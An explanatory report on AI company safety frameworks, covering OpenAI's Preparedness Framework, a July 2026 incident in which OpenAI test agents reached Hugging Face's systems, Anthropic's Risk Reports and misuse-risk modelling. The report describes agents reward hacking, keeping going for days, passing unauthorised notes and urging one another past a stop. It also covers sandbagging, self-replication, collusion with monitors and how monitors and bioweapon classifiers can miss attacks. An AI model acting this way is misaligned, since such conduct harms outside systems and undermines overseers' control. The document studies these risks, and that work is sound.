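
### Tracked risks trigger safeguards

OpenAI measures the three tracked capabilities before each release the framework covers. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development.

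| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
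| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI says one sign of Critical self-improvement, the last entry, would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which would fall well short of that fivefold increase. Google no longer gives a figure for its equivalent threshold, so OpenAI's is easier for outsiders to check.

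The research categories lead mainly to more research. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for them, work on ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible. Each also has a possible response:

- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment.
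- **Sandbagging** means doing worse on a test than in real use. OpenAI would look for ways to bring out the hidden ability, or assume a cautious upper limit.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** means that a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources. OpenAI would move this to the tracked list.
- **Undermining safeguards** includes deceiving people and colluding with the AI models that monitor it. Safeguards for a High or Critical model would have to withstand this.
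- **Nuclear and radiological** covers help with such weapons. OpenAI would strengthen safeguards together with the US government.

### Does "measurable" leave out the least understood risks?

The Preparedness Framework leaves some severe risks off its tracked list, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved them to its research categories partly because it cannot study their development fully without classified information. That secrecy makes the risk harder to measure but no less severe. OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material.

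A good argument for the rule is that a threshold has to trigger something, and a company can't act if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Staff might then ignore the threshold or argue about it at every release.

The argument works less well for sandbagging, because the better a model is at hiding its abilities, the more likely it is to pass every test for the tracked categories. Cheating can also make a model's abilities harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reported in July that METR could not confidently assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had tried to cheat so often. Its cheating had made one of the best-known measures of AI ability unreliable, though the model may have been well understood in other respects.

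The research list is therefore a sensible compromise for risks already identified, but it sets no deadlines. So OpenAI could study autonomous replication for years without deciding what result would justify moving it to the tracked list.

The 2025 framework gives less attention than the 2023 version to risks that nobody has named. In 2023 OpenAI promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns" and said its list was almost certainly incomplete. In 2025 it promised to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% for its commitments to find unnamed risks before release.

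### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded persuasion the same way as its other tracked risks. A model rated "medium" could write text about as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A model rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

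In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories and did not make it a research category. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It planned to rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

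The first reason is fair for an ordinary propaganda campaign, which fails at least two of the tests. It is much weaker for the kind of model that the 2023 framework called "critical". A system that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything might get a laboratory worker to release a pathogen, or an officer to start a war. No such model existed in 2025, but the framework is supposed to prepare for abilities before they exist.

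The second reason would also apply to biological weapons. OpenAI says that a model with Critical biological capability would call for better public policy and pandemic preparedness, which are society-level solutions, yet it still tracks that risk. Critics particularly disliked that persuasion was left off the research list. A research category only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm, so even a risk that failed several of the five tests could have been included.

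In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its own approach, which goes beyond the law in places.

The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and interference in elections. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the first three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no levels for it and is still working out how to assess it.

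OpenAI argues that watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The French fake news sites in Anthropic's report partly support this, because no test of the model could have predicted how few real readers they would attract. However, monitoring finds a campaign only after somebody has started it. Google also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, but at least describes the ability that would cross it.

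### Four behaviours behind the July 2026 incident

During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

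The main pattern was reward hacking, a problem that Amodei and colleagues had listed in 2016. The agents were looking for answers to their test instead of solving it. Most soon had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so many carried on for days. OpenAI's grader contained no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. The researchers found that similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run and that training had reinforced it.

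The agents also kept working on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

This doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour, since agents spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to do something wrong. But OpenAI also found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort, and few of them gave up.

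A third pattern was unauthorised communication between agents. Agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for each other and shared their findings. OpenAI thinks they generalised this behaviour from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

Finally, agents took on each other's goals. One paused after recognising that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and it continued as if it had permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the rest. Vaid's experiments later showed how easily agents copy a teammate's cheating.

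### What the framework had anticipated

The 2025 framework came close to predicting the outcome. Its cybersecurity entry warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computers for running a model's actions). That could weaken the company's ability to track all other risks.

The framework did much less well on the four behaviours. It has no category for reward hacking or for agents that adopt goals from each other. Long-range autonomy covers the ability to keep going without direction, but not an unwillingness to stop. "Undermining safeguards" arguably covers the unauthorised messages, because keeping the agents apart was a safeguard. However, the example given for that category is collusion with a monitor, rather than with other agents doing similar work.

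Most of these gaps exist because the framework mainly lists abilities, while the four patterns are habits that a model can pick up in training without becoming more capable. Two of the research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, include a model's "propensity" to misbehave, but none of the tracked categories do.

The framework also concentrates on releases. It can cover a model during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, but in this case the forecast was wrong. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

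To find out the most an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. This testing is itself hazardous, because the company's most capable models may have the fewest restrictions while staff are checking whether they are dangerous. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this testing.

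OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had improved its monitoring for exactly these behaviours. Much earlier, in late May, one team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was.

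### New priorities, and a slower pace

OpenAI's alignment research now follows the four patterns closely. It is rewarding models in training when they report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority, and others that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions over long periods. These priorities came from an accident rather than from the framework's research list.

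The first results are encouraging. OpenAI built a simulated version of the test from the hardest tasks and put bait in it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, took the bait in 56% of tests when run without production safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra, a newer model, never did. Since OpenAI designed the test around behaviour it already knew about, the result shows less about how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

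Astra raised a separate problem. It had no part in the incident, but on 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how the company had slowed down:

- It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
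- Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff collected more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.
- It now required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is a lot for a safeguard, and the company had not been using this monitoring in the tests that went wrong.

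On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model to receive that rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because the model does not refuse every such request, OpenAI also relies on separate monitoring and restricted access.

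Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that some safety experts already saw the incident itself as a sign of Critical ability. OpenAI has not given either of the models involved a Critical rating, and according to Fortune (2026) it has deactivated the unreleased one. The definition leaves room for disagreement because it depends on how many systems a model can break into without help and how well protected those systems are.

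OpenAI only partly followed its rule for Critical models. The framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. It described the new safeguards in public statements but did not add a Critical standard to the framework.

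### The revision that OpenAI promised

The August statement on pacing said that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. Accounts differed on who would do the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

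OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. This would move the decision to before release, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. At the end of November, *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, which none of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds address.

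OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. In the 2025 version, the company says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches a Critical level.

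## Anthropic's Risk Reports of 2026

OpenAI's framework missed much of the July incident partly because it concentrates on releases. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of the company's models at once, including those that only its own staff use. Anthropic uses them to rate the danger that remains after its safeguards, in words such as "very low". The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February, and the second on 14 August.

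### How Anthropic chooses its threats

An appendix to the February report lists Anthropic's criteria for prioritizing threats. The company looks for threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood. Its staff sometimes roughly estimate expected damages by multiplying probability by severity, and sometimes reason informally. AI must also have a clear role in the threat, adding risk beyond what other technology and background conditions already create.

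Anthropic then compares each scenario with past attacks and gives lower priority to kinds that have been rare or done little damage, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological attacks have been rare, so biological weapons are probably included under that exception, on the argument that AI could supply expertise that would-be attackers used to lack. This may well be right, but past attacks can't confirm it.

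A threat also gets higher priority if work on it would help with other threats, or if there would be little early warning of it. The second criterion is similar to OpenAI's test for instantaneous harm.

Sabotage, in which an AI system tampers with the work of an organisation that relies on it, is harder to rank because it may do no visible damage itself. Anthropic measures it by how much it would raise the chance of a later catastrophe. If successful sabotage would raise that chance from 2% to 3%, for example, it would increase the expected harm from the catastrophe by half.

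Anthropic argues that studying a few threats closely produces stronger safeguards than spreading its staff across many, and that some of the work also helps with other threats. For example, engineers who have built a filter for questions about biological weapons already know much of what they need to build one for another subject.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that a company with a short list of risks will neglect everything else, and finds it odd that Anthropic's list omits cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both track. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks Anthropic still needs to deal with the risk.

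Anthropic also studies other harms, including criminal hacking and job losses, but doesn't rate them in the Risk Reports. The company bases its overall judgement that its work benefits society partly on the ratings being low, so a serious risk that isn't rated could leave that judgement unchanged.

### Four threats and their ratings

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary written for security specialists, describes how the ratings changed.

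| Threat | What Anthropic fears | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) | An AI system tampers with an organisation's work or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or misaligned AI gains dangerous new abilities | Very low | Low |
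| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain them | Very low but not negligible | Raised, but no higher than low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No increase reported |

Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research rose from very low in its February table to low. The commentary lists only two increases, for misalignment and known weapons, and incorrectly describes automated research as a risk that "stays" at low.

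Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating even though it had narrowed its definition of the threat. In February the definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. In an April update, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August its arguments still supported a rating of very low for the pathways it had studied, but it chose low because it had become less certain.

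One source of uncertainty was Model 2, an internal Anthropic model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was the company's strongest model with outside users at the time. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

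Anthropic had lost much of its ability to measure the risk from automated research because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on another test, which measured how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers. But a broad index of capabilities put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. If Model 2 was trained mainly for internal research, that could explain both results.

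Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, gives a more exact threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

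Doubling the speed means getting two years of progress in one. If AI training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, through three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms, the doubled pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. METR's October estimate for Anthropic is right at this threshold, but its range includes values above and below it.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons in May. It now asks whether a model could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways AI could help such a team.

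For each risk, Anthropic estimates how much its own models add to the danger from other companies' models, and how large the danger would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second estimate is a useful check on the argument that a release does little harm because competitors already offer something similar.

### Eight pathways in four pairs

For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways to a catastrophe:

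| What the AI system affects | First pathway | Second pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | It holds back effort across many projects | It undermines particular projects |
| Future AI models | It leaves hidden flaws in code | It corrupts their training data |
| Human control over it | It copies itself elsewhere and operates independently | It keeps running unnoticed inside the company |
| Other organisations | It undermines research at other AI developers | It undermines decisions in major governments |

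The method began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The team had hoped to argue that the model lacked dangerous abilities, that it was aligned, and that the company could control it. None of these arguments was strong enough alone, because the model could already do some frightening things if nobody monitored it.

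### Breaking the risk into factors

In February Anthropic assessed the pathways one at a time. In August it broke the total risk from misalignment, $R$, into parts and argued that each was small. $R$ is the catastrophic harm that the company expects from its current models' misalignment after safeguards are applied.

The first step separates harm by pathway and by cause:

$$R = R_{\text{cov}} + R_{\text{unc}} + R_{\text{eng}}$$

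Here $R_{\text{cov}}$ is the harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through one of the eight covered pathways. $R_{\text{unc}}$ is the harm from misalignment that also arises naturally but acts through a pathway not on the list. $R_{\text{eng}}$ is the harm from misalignment that a person or another AI system engineered, for example by tampering with training data.

The next step divides the covered part by what Anthropic knows:

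$$R_{\text{cov}} = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{perv}} + R_{\text{ctx}}$$

$R_{\text{known}}$ covers misalignment that the company has reason to think exists. The other two terms cover severe misalignment that it doesn't know about. Pervasive misalignment ($R_{\text{perv}}$) occurs across a broad range of situations, so tests would probably reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment ($R_{\text{ctx}}$) occurs in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Mowshowitz points out that one such condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which would make context-dependent misalignment at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

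Each of the three terms is then a product:

$$R_k = P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

The subscript $k$ is the kind of misalignment, which can be known, pervasive or context-dependent. $P_k$ is the probability that this kind occurs, and $H_k$ is the harm it would do on average without safeguards. $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Because $U_k$ is a share of harm rather than of incidents, it is 0.9 if safeguards stop nine incidents out of ten but the tenth would do 90% of the harm.

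The numbers below are invented and use a scale on which a full catastrophe counts as 1,000 points. They roughly follow Anthropic's judgements in the second column.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | $P$ | $H$ | $U$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but would do little catastrophic harm, and safeguards would probably stop it | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely, and safeguards would be only somewhat likely to stop it | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
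| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with less confidence, and safeguards would probably stop it | 0.02 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The covered risk comes to 0.9 points. If uncovered pathways add 0.3 and engineered misalignment adds 0.1, the total is 1.3 points, with the least likely kind contributing the most.

Nearly all of these judgements depend on the claim that Anthropic's models are poor at planning or acting against its oversight without leaving evidence. The company's reasons include tests in which the models reasoned badly when they couldn't write their thoughts down. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

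If it is false, pervasive misalignment might be ten times as likely and safeguards might miss 90% of its harm, which would raise that row from 0.5 to 9 points. If safeguards also missed half the harm from context-dependent misalignment, that row would rise from 0.2 to 1. The total would be 10.6 points, about eight times the original figure. The formula treats the factors as separate inputs, but one mistake could change several of them at once.

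Mowshowitz agrees that the formulas are true but doubts that anyone can measure their inputs. The formulas are still useful for finding where two people disagree. For example, someone who accepts every row of the table could reject the low total because of $R_{\text{unc}}$, which the table leaves out.

### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic rates the risk from pathways outside its list of eight as low, largely because its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight. Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary but insufficient. When a company has designed its safeguards around eight dangers, success against those eight is little evidence that the safeguards would work against a ninth.

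The list has changed little, from nine pathways in the 2025 pilot to eight in 2026. That could mean it is nearly complete, or that similar people keep thinking of similar dangers. Bowman called the nine "representative", which is a weaker claim than calling them sufficient.

Real incidents offer a better test because Anthropic didn't choose them. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and most of the harm was incidental. Mowshowitz finds the eight pathways almost "cartoonish" in their villainy by comparison. Anthropic's April update included harm that is only a side effect of a misaligned action, so its scope was wide enough to cover such incidents. But several pathways are easier to imagine with a scheming model than with one pursuing a high score, and people looking for scheming may overlook score-seeking.

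A possible ninth pathway is misalignment that spreads from one AI system to another while both are in use, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that Anthropic was the only AI company that had explicitly discussed this risk, in its report on Claude Mythos, but the risk has no entry of its own among the eight pathways.

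### Would Anthropic have noticed?

Several of the company's arguments start from the fact that it has seen no severe misalignment. How much that proves depends on how likely the company was to see it. If $p$ is the probability of a hidden problem before anyone looks and $d$ is the chance that monitoring would have revealed it by now, the probability after seeing nothing is

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{nothing seen}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

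In an invented example, the probability of a problem starts at 5%. If monitoring would reveal the problem 95% of the time, seeing nothing lowers the probability to about 0.3%. If monitoring would reveal it only half the time, seeing nothing lowers the probability only to about 2.6%.

The February report contains some evidence about $d$. A second AI model monitored staff's use of Claude for programming and caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. For more than nine in ten employees, it checked at least 10% of Claude's code edits and commands. At 10% coverage, a single bad action would have about a 9% chance of being detected (0.10 × 0.91). The chance of detecting at least one would rise to about 61% over ten independent attempts and to over 99% over fifty. Anthropic similarly argued in August that a misaligned model would probably try more than once and get caught.

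The true coverage was higher, because the monitor also read the earlier actions in each session. But the attempts might not be independent, since a model that could tell when it was being watched might act only at other times. The monitor raised around 10,000 alerts a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter, so the chance that a person would see a real attack was unknown.

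Events since then suggest that the company can miss things. After the incident at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real websites. In a letter from his office, US congressman Greg Casar asked whether the company could confirm that there were no others. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Even so, it did not find an incident from January until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

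In February, Anthropic wrote that it had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal, but the January incident had already happened. That incident is a reason to choose a lower value for $d$, even though it may not have involved such a goal and a model reaching the internet during a test is far from a catastrophe.

### METR's reviews

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's case with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating for automated research. One weakness was a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and METR (2026) recommended asking more people, framing the questions differently and offering finer-grained answer options.

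METR nevertheless agreed with the rating because of evidence that had emerged since Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The lack of reports is another inference from not having seen a problem, but it is stronger here because thousands of outsiders were using the model and would have had good reason to announce such a result.

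METR was more positive about the separate sabotage report on the same model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic appears to have responded by revising its work rather than publishing a rebuttal. It sent METR a new draft on 3 March, which METR also reviewed and expected the public version to follow.

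The August report came out without an outside review. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has had the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should for the next report.

### Eleven months without a filter

The risk rating for known weapons rose because of a mistake at Anthropic, not a new ability in a model. In May 2025, as part of its stronger safeguards, the company introduced classifiers, separate AI programs that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges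 with the models in that time.

In safety engineering terms, the hazard was that people could use a capable model without the safeguard that Anthropic believed was in place. Whether harm followed depended on who those people were and what they asked. Most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but the threat model concerns rare individuals, and Anthropic couldn't assume that a group as large as 50,000 contained none.

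The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report, which listed the classifiers among its main protections and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The company tested the classifiers by paying outsiders to find ways past them (a bug bounty) and by searching for publicly known tricks. These tests measure how well a classifier works when it is running, so they can't reveal a channel where nobody has switched it on.

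STPA is better suited to this kind of fault. To diagram the control structure, an analyst would have had to draw an arrow from the classifier to each group of users, and a feedback arrow to confirm that the classifier was running. Even comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier checks each day would probably have exposed the gap within days.

### From ratings to deadlines

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but it came to think that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

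Anthropic's plans include a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments but that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. It hopes public deadlines will make its departments work together. Several goals are part of its planned response to automated research, which it thinks could become possible as soon as early 2027.

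The table, based on the current roadmap and on Anthropic's *Previous goals*, shows the main research and security goals as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how data retention affects the detection of misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new dated goal |
| Study extreme security and build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026, with part of the work moved back from 15 May | Broadly completed, with little work on physical security |
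| Check training data and model behaviour against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Find ways past the biological classifiers better than bug bounty participants can | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for trouble | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
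| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | In progress |

The clearest success was the search for ways past the classifiers, a goal Anthropic had set with only moderate confidence. It compared an automated system with bug bounty participants on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

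The goal of recording all development work addresses the failures of 2026 more directly. A central record could show that a classifier had stopped covering some users, or that a model had reached the internet during a test. It would also help counter several misalignment pathways, so it fits Anthropic's preference for work that addresses more than one threat.

The constitution goal had the weakest result. Anthropic says it kept the constitution up to date and made more use of research into its models' internal workings. But it tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

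That may be a sensible way to save effort, but it again relies on not having seen a problem. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had planted faulty data in the samples and confirmed that the checks found it. The company raised its misalignment rating in August, and since October its roadmap has had no dated research goal under "Alignment". Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals would be most effective and will publish more, but it hasn't said when.

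## Estimating a misuse risk step by step

Anthropic's formula for misalignment multiplies judgements that are very hard to check. Misuse is easier to break down, because there are records of past crimes. A team can estimate the risk from a pathway by estimating how many people would try it, how often, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. It estimates each factor twice, once for a world without useful AI and once for a world where attackers have it.

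Take the kind of fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million, in which criminals pose as a victim's colleagues. The expected harm per year is

$$H = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of criminal groups, $A$ is the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage per success. The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplies harm by | Share of the rise |
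|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 26% |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 2 | 44% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | 1 | 0% |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$20 million** | **$96 million** | **4.8** | **100%** |

The shares come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For the chance of success, for example, ln 2 ÷ ln 4.8 is 0.44.

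Changing one factor at a time and adding up the results would understate the rise in harm. The extra groups alone would add $10 million, the extra attempts $12 million and the higher chance of success $20 million, for a total of $42 million. The actual rise is $76 million, because the new groups also make more attempts and succeed more often. Uplift studies usually measure only the chance of success. A company that relied on such a study here would expect harm of $40 million and miss more than half of the rise.

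### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks, has built models of this kind for cybercrime and espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines types of attacker, target and attack into nine scenarios. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to a leading state's top cyber unit. The targets include small firms, electricity companies and a weapons manufacturer.

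The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably. That's a sensible way to spend limited time, but it means readers can't infer from the nine models how often AI helps attackers in general.

For each scenario the team first estimated the harm without useful AI. In one, criminals lock a small firm's files and demand a ransom:

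$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attempts} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million a year}$$

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per successful attack. The ransom adds only $165,000, because the team assumed 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The average payment was hard to estimate, since published figures cover different years and sizes of company and go as high as $3.9 million. As a check, the team calculated that the criminals would earn perhaps $150,000 each after costs, which seemed plausible.

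The 6.4% chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of an attack. The team split each attack into steps using a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any included step fails. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. Five steps that each work 60% of the time give an overall chance of about 8%. If AI raised each step's chance to 70%, the overall chance would more than double, to about 17%.

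### From test scores to dollars

To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed to link a model's test results to what criminals could do with it. It chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, experts answered questions of roughly this form: if an AI system could solve this task and all the easier ones, how many groups would attack?

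The ransomware model has ten such factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, then make them all again after a group discussion. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

Nine people couldn't do this for every scenario, so for the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

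The last step carries the uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and records the answer. It repeats this many thousands of times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Each repetition takes all its values from the same expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest.

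In the fraud example, suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Assuming they follow a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the total could be off by a factor of $3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$, so the $96 million becomes a range from about $11 million to $864 million. If all four errors went the same way, the total would be off by a factor of 81.

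Murray and colleagues found ranges about as wide. These are the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small firms:

| Estimate | AI level | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Best AI of October 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| | AI that solves every benchmark task | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per group | Best AI of October 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
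| | AI that solves every benchmark task | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Harm per year | Best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
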